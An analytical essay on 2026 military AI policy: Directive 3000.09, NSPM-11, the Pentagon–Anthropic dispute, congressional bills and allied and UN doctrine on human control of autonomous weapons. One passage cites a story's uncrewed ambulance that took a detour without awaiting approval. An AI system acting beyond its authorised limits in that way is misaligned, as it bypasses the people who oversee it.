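The central rule is that a weapon's design must let the people who command and operate it apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The armed services must also certify that operators are trained to do so. But nobody has to approve each target, watch the weapon while it operates or consult evidence other than the weapon's own, and there is no minimum time for a decision. A commander who chooses the area, the time and the type of target, then launches an approved weapon that nobody supervises, may have exercised enough judgement. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the standard was deliberately vague because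 the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances.

The directive defines autonomous weapons as those that can attack without further human intervention, and sets out how to get one approved. Officials sometimes describe it as stricter than this. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official cites it as maintaining that a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", which may be how American forces have behaved in practice.

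The directive combines the two views of command. Its central phrase is human-centred, but much of the rest concerns testing and reliability, which would also be needed to automate more decisions. People on both sides can therefore accept it. However, two officials could apply the central phrase to the same weapon and reach opposite conclusions without either being clearly wrong.

The rules also depend on having people to apply them. AI in weapons must follow the Pentagon's Responsible AI pathway, a 2022 plan that lists 64 efforts. GAO found 29 of them unfinished in April 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). In February the office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and its working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*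 (Liang, 2026) adds that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds. These problems leave fewer people to check whether weapons are safe, though they do not prove that any particular weapon is unsafe.

### The changes of 2026

On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. A memorandum he issued that month called for an "AI-first" force. This comes close to a purely technology-centred view, because it treats wider and faster use of AI as a goal in itself. The word "lawful" leaves the Pentagon considerable freedom. Hegseth cannot change the law of war, but the directive on autonomous weapons is policy that the Pentagon can rewrite.

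In April the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine but has not published it. Bloomberg reported on 25 June that the doctrine describes a future in which AI systems initiate actions while people monitor them. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Russian state agency's Chinese-language summary of Western reporting, adds that people initiate actions under the current rules. It also reports that the speed of future wars and rivals' success with AI may require American forces to start using fully autonomous systems. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision resulted from several years of study.

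If these accounts are right, the doctrine centres on humans now but would shift towards technology in the future. This would matter a great deal in practice, because officers would move from making decisions (in the loop) to monitoring them (on the loop). Sputnik refers to human control rather than monitoring, which would be a stronger safeguard, but the difference may come from translation. Outsiders can't settle the point until the Pentagon publishes the text.

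President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It orders agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, with annual reviews afterwards.

NSPM-11 takes a technology-centred approach to adoption but a human-centred approach to authority. It praises an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" and defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so software cannot hold a place in it. It protects human judgement less strongly. It omits the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and its specific clause on commanders' accountability concerns free speech, surveillance and privacy, not targeting. The nearest requirement is that systems be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action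 as needed. A supervisor with a veto would meet that requirement, and an engineer who corrected the software after a bad attack might also meet it.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. No new version of the directive appeared to be public by early December, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or finished the text without releasing it. Just Security had recommended that the update explain how narrow a target group must be and clarify where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps fit into the categories.

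Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update because he trusts the military to put reliability first. Armed forces have a strong interest in weapons that don't hit their own troops. But a weapon can reliably hit the target it was given even when that target is a school, as in Minab, so reliability does not determine how much time people should have to question a target.

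### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's January order raised the question of whether a supplier may limit how the military uses its technology. Anthropic insisted on keeping its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

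NSPM-11 develops the administration's case, which is based on the chain of command. The argument is that elected leaders and the commanders under them, rather than software companies, are accountable for how the country fights. A supplier that can forbid a use or switch off a model might do so during a war. The memorandum therefore requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or significantly change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm analysis, interprets the contract rule as referring to companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

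The case for Anthropic's limit on weapons is partly technical. A developer may know better than its customer where a model fails, and language models can fail in ways that ordinary weapons tests miss. In Chupilkin's experiment, adding one sentence changed how willing models were to start a war. The case is also legal, because "any lawful use" offers little protection where Congress has passed no law and the customer can rewrite its own policy.

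Both positions reserve some decisions for people. The administration wants people in the chain of command to decide how AI is used, and Anthropic's terms would have required people to select targets. The Pentagon would have given up little in the short term by accepting the limit on weapons, because the directive already requires testing and, in most cases, senior review before such a weapon enters service. The dispute therefore seems to have been mainly about who sets the rule.

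The administration has the better argument on that question, because a private contract is a poor way to decide how a democracy fights. A contract is also a weak safeguard, since the Pentagon can buy from another company. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's AI chief said in a June court filing that a version of xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven's work during the Iran war. But this argument for public authority supports having Congress set limits rather than having none.

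### Congress

In a letter to Hegseth sent a week after NSPM-11, Senator Gallego argued for caution on mostly military grounds. He warned that hastily fielded weapons could kill American or allied troops as well as civilians. Allies might respond by denying access to their bases or airspace, which gives an enemy a reason to trick a weapon into causing such an incident. The letter's six questions also cover AI-enabled decision support, which the directive does not cover. Gallego later told NOTUS that taking people out of the kill chain makes it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war. Hegseth's office had not replied to the letter by then.

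Several senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June. Elissa Slotkin's bill would require developers to show that an AI system for using force makes no more errors than trained human operators. Anyone who argues for automation because humans make errors has to make this comparison, but it would take many trials. If trained crews make one wrongful attack in 1,000 engagements, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without a wrongful attack to be 95 per cent confident that the system is no worse. Adam Schiff's bill would require tests with a realistic civilian presence. On an empty test range, testers cannot measure how often a weapon mistakes civilians for soldiers.

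The Senate Armed Services Committee based its own provisions largely on a bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and in June included them in its draft of the annual defence bill. Liang reports that they would require:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or stop the system
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- enough data for people to monitor the system
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
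- a central record of failures and near misses

The draft would also forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, and would have the Pentagon study how AI affects soldiers' skills. The study could provide some of the missing evidence on whether officers who rely on AI lose their judgement.

These provisions are human-centred and turn part of a vague phrase into features that an inspector can check. They leave out some conditions that make a human decision worthwhile. Just Security notes that none of the senators' bills settles how much time, information and independence an operator needs. Giving an officer a stop button and 20 seconds to use it might satisfy the Senate text. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it mixes the two views much as the directive does.

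The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon. But it would go further by extending Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". The extension could cover software such as Maven, which now falls outside the directive although it influences far more strikes than autonomous weapons do.

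The House passed its bill on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) includes sections on standards for autonomous defences against small drones and on autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. Negotiators often drop or soften what a committee proposed. The June provisions on human judgement were not yet law, because a negotiated text still needs votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

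Horowitz thinks Congress could make a difference by legislating on the human role in decisions about force. A statute would bind future defence secretaries, who can otherwise change the directive themselves. But statutes are slow to amend, and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI can be out of date in six months. Congress could reduce this problem by defining the human role in law, such as who must be able to stop an attack, and leaving the technical tests to the Pentagon.

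### Autonomous Warfare Command

The Senate committee's June draft also proposed a command for robotics and autonomous systems. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum of 30 November with a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memorandum, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act.

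The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems and to win "the cost exchange", meaning to make each exchange of weapons cost the enemy more. This technology-centred programme concerns supply more than decisions, and people fly many drones by remote control.

The ratio of drones to operators can still affect who decides. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, each person supervised four simulated drones. At that ratio, a force with 10,000 drones in the air would need 2,500 operators on every shift. If it had only 500, each would have to supervise 20. To reduce that load, the force could fly fewer drones or let them do more without an operator's approval. A command set up to buy drones in bulk could therefore reduce human control by buying them faster than it trains operators.

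### Mission command and machines

Delegating to machines can look like an extension of the US Army's mission-command doctrine, which emphasizes the commander's intent. The directive uses similar language, requiring a weapon to act within limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions".

The directive stops resembling mission command when something unexpected happens. Under mission command, a lieutenant whose orders no longer fit the situation should use disciplined initiative to achieve what the commander wanted. The directive instead requires a weapon that can't complete its attack within the intended limits to stop or request more input, which is closer to prescriptive command. This is probably the right rule for weapons, because tests reveal least about how a machine will behave in situations nobody foresaw. The uncrewed ambulance in Hepworth and colleagues' story, which took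 a long detour without waiting for a reply, is exempt from this rule only because it is unarmed.

The directive also moves some decisions up the hierarchy. Even the combatant commanders, who run operations in whole regions, need specific senior approval to use an autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories. A battalion commander could have more freedom to send a platoon into a village than to send an autonomous drone there. Some loss of local freedom seems justified, because a sound decision to use the drone requires both the local knowledge that mission command relies on and knowledge of the drone, which senior reviewers in Washington have more of.

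NSPM-11's definition of the chain of command suggests that a lieutenant who launches an autonomous weapon is not delegating authority to a subordinate. If only individuals belong to the chain, the lieutenant has chosen a means of attack and is still the person who decided to use force. Mission command then applies between the general and the lieutenant, and it still holds if the general states the purpose and the lieutenant can decide whether to use the weapon, tighten its limits or call it off. If headquarters sets the limits, software chooses the target and the lieutenant only presses a button, the lieutenant has less initiative than under a traditional detailed order, which a person would carry out.

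## Doctrine in other states and in international texts

The American directive on autonomous weapons does not cover headquarters software such as Maven. British and Australian policies do, but they are no more precise than the directive about how much of a decision a person must make. China and Russia also endorse human control. However, China has proposed a ban so narrow that it might cover no real weapon, and Russia wants each state to decide what control means.

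### Britain

Britain's main text is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. Its standard is "meaningful human control", exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". The UK government's *Ambitious Safe and Responsible* (2022) had already required such involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, describes the British standard as "appropriate human oversight". The nearest phrase in JSP 936 is "appropriate oversight", which appears in a foreword written partly with AI, while the rules use the stronger phrase "meaningful human control".

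The Ministry thinks compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does, so JSP 936 does not list acceptable and unacceptable systems. Each project gets an ethical risk rating. The services can approve low-risk projects themselves, while the riskiest go to one of the Ministry's top civil servants or, exceptionally, to ministers. Under the American directive, by contrast, who must review a weapon depends mainly on who selects its targets.

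The British rules also cover software that detects objects or suggests courses of action. Any document produced with AI must say so, which would have alerted readers of the false American report about a Chinese ship. When software advises an operator, the project team should identify other sources of information, so that people can tell how much the software influences decisions. A relevant expert should also check the output when AI supports risky decisions. JSP 936 uses "must" for obligations and "should" for recommendations, so the labelling is compulsory, but the other two measures, which are the most likely to catch a wrong target, are optional.

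JSP 936 draws on both views of command. It calls humans "unique moral agents" who keep responsibility for what AI does, and requires projects to show that dividing tasks between people and machines leaves no gap in accountability. But it accepts that the reasons for an individual AI decision may be impossible to explain, and relies on testing instead. Where AI replaces a human decision, a project may argue that the risk is no greater than before, a test that a supporter of the technology-centred view could accept. The Ministry describes much of the document as an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist in 2024.

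### Australia and NATO

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) states that "accountability cannot be transferred to a technology" and requires every AI capability to have an identifiable Accountable Officer. This fits Australian command doctrine, under which commanders who delegate a decision still answer for the result.

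The policy's examples of Accountable Officers are officials who manage, sponsor or design a capability, and the officer is usually not the commander who approves a strike. The role passes from one official to another as the system moves from purchase into service. Everyone else remains accountable for their own contribution. An investigator could therefore establish who had accepted a targeting program's known weaknesses, which is often hard to find out. The policy does not specify how much checking by the approving commander is enough.

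Nor does it require a person in the loop. The Accountable Officer chooses a "control model" to suit the technology, with examples ranging from direct human oversight to machines teaming with other machines. Australia must also review whether new weapons could be used lawfully, as required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The Cove suggests repeating such reviews for decision-support software when a supplier updates or replaces its model. Otherwise a force could use a program quite different from the one its lawyers examined.

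NATO has made mission command its overarching command philosophy, but Hepworth and colleagues cite research by Sjøgren and Nilsson that found considerable differences in how Western forces practise it. NATO's principles for AI, adopted in 2021, require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and add that "clear human responsibility shall apply". The word "human" applies only to responsibility, so an ally could let software select targets within set limits and still comply, provided that a named person was responsible for the result.

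| | Operative words | Covers headquarters targeting software? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | No |
| Britain | "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" | Yes |
| Australia | "Accountability cannot be transferred to a technology" | Yes |
| NATO | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with "clear human responsibility" | Yes |

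### China

Chinese strategists expect a new kind of war, which they call "intelligentised". In their account, mechanised war depended on firepower and movement, and "informationised" war on networks. In intelligentised war, the advantage goes to the side whose AI helps it understand the situation and decide faster. China declared in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". In 2022, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up the development of uncrewed, intelligent combat capabilities.

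Some Chinese officers take the technology-centred view further than most Americans do. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania describes how Chen Hanghui, of the Army Command College, predicted that combat would eventually become too fast for the human brain and that people would have to give machines most of the decisions. Like the American argument about speed, his prediction applies much better to missile defence than to moving an army across the Taiwan Strait.

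China also has its own reason to automate. Since the mid-2010s its military newspapers have complained of the "five incapables", meaning some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Software that assessed the situation and proposed a plan could help with most of these. Kania thinks such doubts about personnel could make China more willing than the United States to take people out of the loop.

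The complaints are weaker evidence of a plan to automate than they may seem. Dennis Blasko, a former American military attaché in Beijing, shows in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019) that such self-criticism is common, and the usual remedy is more training and education. China last fought a major war in 1979, so its officers have had little chance to learn from combat, and its engineers also have little combat data to train or test a model.

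Centralised command is another possible motive for China's interest in AI. Chinese units have both a commander and a political commissar, and party committees make major decisions collectively, although commanders can act first in an emergency. In Australia, by contrast, the chief of the force assigns command only to individuals. Larry Wortzel asks in *The PLA and Mission Command* (2024) whether party control is too rigid for China to adopt mission command. If Chinese leaders are reluctant to trust junior officers, AI could appeal to them because it would let headquarters direct more units in detail. It could also help units carry on when an enemy cuts their communications, but only if leaders were willing to give software authority that they withhold from junior officers.

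An experiment in Shijiazhuang suggests that China is not yet willing to let AI command real forces. In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at a college of China's National Defence University had built an AI commander for simulated joint operations. It made decisions without human involvement and stood in for senior officers, who were too few and too busy to take part in many simulations. The researchers modelled its personality on an experienced commander and limited its memory so that it would forget things as a person does. It had supreme command in the simulation, but the military confined it to the laboratory because the Communist Party insists on controlling the armed forces.

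Other Chinese specialists doubt that the technology is ready. Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). Many of the writers worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and inadequate testing, and some feared that unreliable systems would cause accidents or escalation. Those who want people to keep deciding can quote Mao Zedong, who wrote in 1938 that people, not weapons, decide wars. These writers mostly agree with Chen that China needs military AI, but disagree about how far and how soon to hand over decisions. Their articles show what Chinese specialists debate in public, which may differ from what the armed forces are building.

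Officially, China insists on human control. In a 2021 position paper, it called on states to keep weapons under human control and to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. In 2018 it had supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition required five features:

- the weapon is lethal
- no human intervenes at any point in its task
- nobody can stop it once it has started
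- it kills indiscriminately
- it learns and expands its abilities beyond what people expect

In 2022 China proposed treating autonomous weapons as unacceptable only if they met a set of criteria, one of which was that they could not be switched off. A drone that picked its own targets would therefore escape the ban if it had an off switch. Hepworth and colleagues call the criteria technologically and logically implausible. The proposal would allow other highly autonomous weapons if people could control and suspend them, a category that would probably include every weapon a state wanted to build. "Human control" in Chinese statements may refer to the leadership's control of its forces as much as to an officer's control of a weapon.

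### Russia

Russia has argued in UN working papers that people should control autonomous weapons but that each state should choose the form of control. It could therefore consider limits set before launch sufficient, without requiring anyone to monitor the weapon afterwards. At the UN talks in November 2026, Russia again argued that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia's V2U drone, which reportedly needs no operator, is better evidence of Russian practice than the working papers, but one drone does not show what Russian commanders usually allow.

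### From "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate" control

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. Campaigners had long wanted any agreement to require meaningful human control. The Dutch chair's draft, known as the rolling text, came to use "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead.

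The newer phrase makes it easier for states to agree, because the amount of control can vary. A warship's defences against missiles might need only a supervisor, while an attack in a town might need a person to approve each target. "Meaningful" suggests a minimum that applies everywhere, so its supporters like it and some armed forces do not. But supporters of meaningful control also accept that it depends on circumstances, so the two phrases differ less than they seem to. *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), by the British advocacy group Article 36, treated a similar phrase in an earlier draft as equivalent to meaningful control.

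What a treaty text requires or bans matters more than the adjective it uses for control. The November 2024 draft included a ban on using weapons that operate without context-appropriate control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The draft of 18 December 2025, the group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), still called for such control. But Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that it no longer made clear that weapons without this control should be banned. Negotiators had also deleted a duty to make the weapons' effects "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable", although an officer who cannot predict what a weapon will do has little control over it.

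In early 2026 the chair also moved the phrase from the section on existing humanitarian law to the one on duties specific to autonomous weapons, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* describes. Leaving it under existing law would have implied that all states already have to keep human control. The move makes human control look more like a new duty, which states outside the agreement could ignore.

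More than 70 states supported negotiating on the basis of the text by early September, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 5 September the group agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Agreement seems to have required weaker wording. Greece said during the session that it preferred the original paragraph on human judgement but could accept "control and human judgment", according to a United Nations transcript. Hankyoreh 21, a South Korean news magazine, reported in October that phrases on human control and protection had disappeared from the text. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text didn't reflect all the progress made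 but was good enough to start negotiating a treaty.

That did not happen at the convention's review conference, which ended on 21 November. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one, but the United States, Russia and others opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST reports that the conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an international instrument. States will decide only at the end whether it should be binding. The 2026 meetings produced a shared definition and a timetable, but no agreed minimum of human control.

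### Promises outside a treaty

The United States launched the non-binding *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The declaration commits states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, make informed judgements and "mitigate the risk of automation bias", a psychological problem that such texts rarely name.

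This is more specific than a general call for human control, because it addresses the risk that a person in the loop may simply agree with the machine. But the declaration relies on training, which still has only weak evidence behind it, and sets no test of success. Australia's policy is meant to implement the declaration and requires training, but it uses the word "bias" only for unintended bias in AI systems, not for people's excessive trust in them.

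In a narrower statement in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. The statement concerns the final decision, so either country could still use AI for early warning or to recommend a response. A leader with ten minutes to consider a false alarm from an AI system would have full authority over the decision but might have no better information than the system provided.

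Accounts of Xi's talks with President Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026 differ. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke writes that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. She writes that China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

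Bessent's version would be the broadest of these commitments, because it covers all military decisions made with AI. It could also require very little, since an officer who sets a drone's limits hours before an attack is "involved" in what it does. Without a written text, neither government can hold the other to a particular interpretation, and officers on both sides have no new rule to follow.

### One target list, three allies

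Differences in wording become a practical problem when allies fight together. Suppose that an American headquarters uses AI to produce a list of targets and divides them among American, British and Australian units. All three countries must obey the law of war, but the American directive does not apply to the software. JSP 936 requires a British official to be satisfied that foreign AI, or data related to it, meets British policy, but it is less clear whether this applies when Britain receives only a finished list. Australian policy makes people accountable for using the list, but has no agreed procedure for checking it.

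The Cove describes a hypothetical strike decision facing an Australian commander. At 2.47 a.m., a partner's model recommends a target with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide and has never met the analysts who spent 16 hours studying the target. The commander asks, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The strike goes well, but only because the commander happened to improvise a good procedure.

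The article proposes that operators read out the confidence score, the model's name and any doubts about the data before a commander approves a target. It also suggests five questions for the legal officer, including whether the evidence would identify a lawful target without the AI. The questions are good, but the legal officer in the article's story has only 30 seconds for all five, so staff would have to answer most of them before the target reached the commander.

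An ally's stricter rules may also keep its own forces from attacking a wrong target without protecting the people there, because another unit may attack it instead. Suppose headquarters assigns British staff all 60 entries on a target list, and they insist on an independent source for each one. Each check takes six minutes, so two teams can finish 40 in two hours. If headquarters then passes the other 20 to a unit that accepts the list as it stands, and one entry in 20 is wrong, that unit will on average attack one wrong target.

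Allies have long handled such differences by letting each country refuse missions, as Australian officers could during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. When allies share an AI target list, a country that refuses a target should also tell the headquarters that produced the list why. If British staff find that a supposed barracks is now a clinic but only decline to attack it, the entry may reappear in another country's queue.

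Three officers who approve the same file do not provide three independent checks. The target list would need to include its sources, the date of the latest image and the threshold used to select targets, so that each ally could compare it with its own evidence. Secrecy may prevent some of this, but an ally that can't see the evidence can still ask for a new image or refuse the target if its commander has the time and authority.
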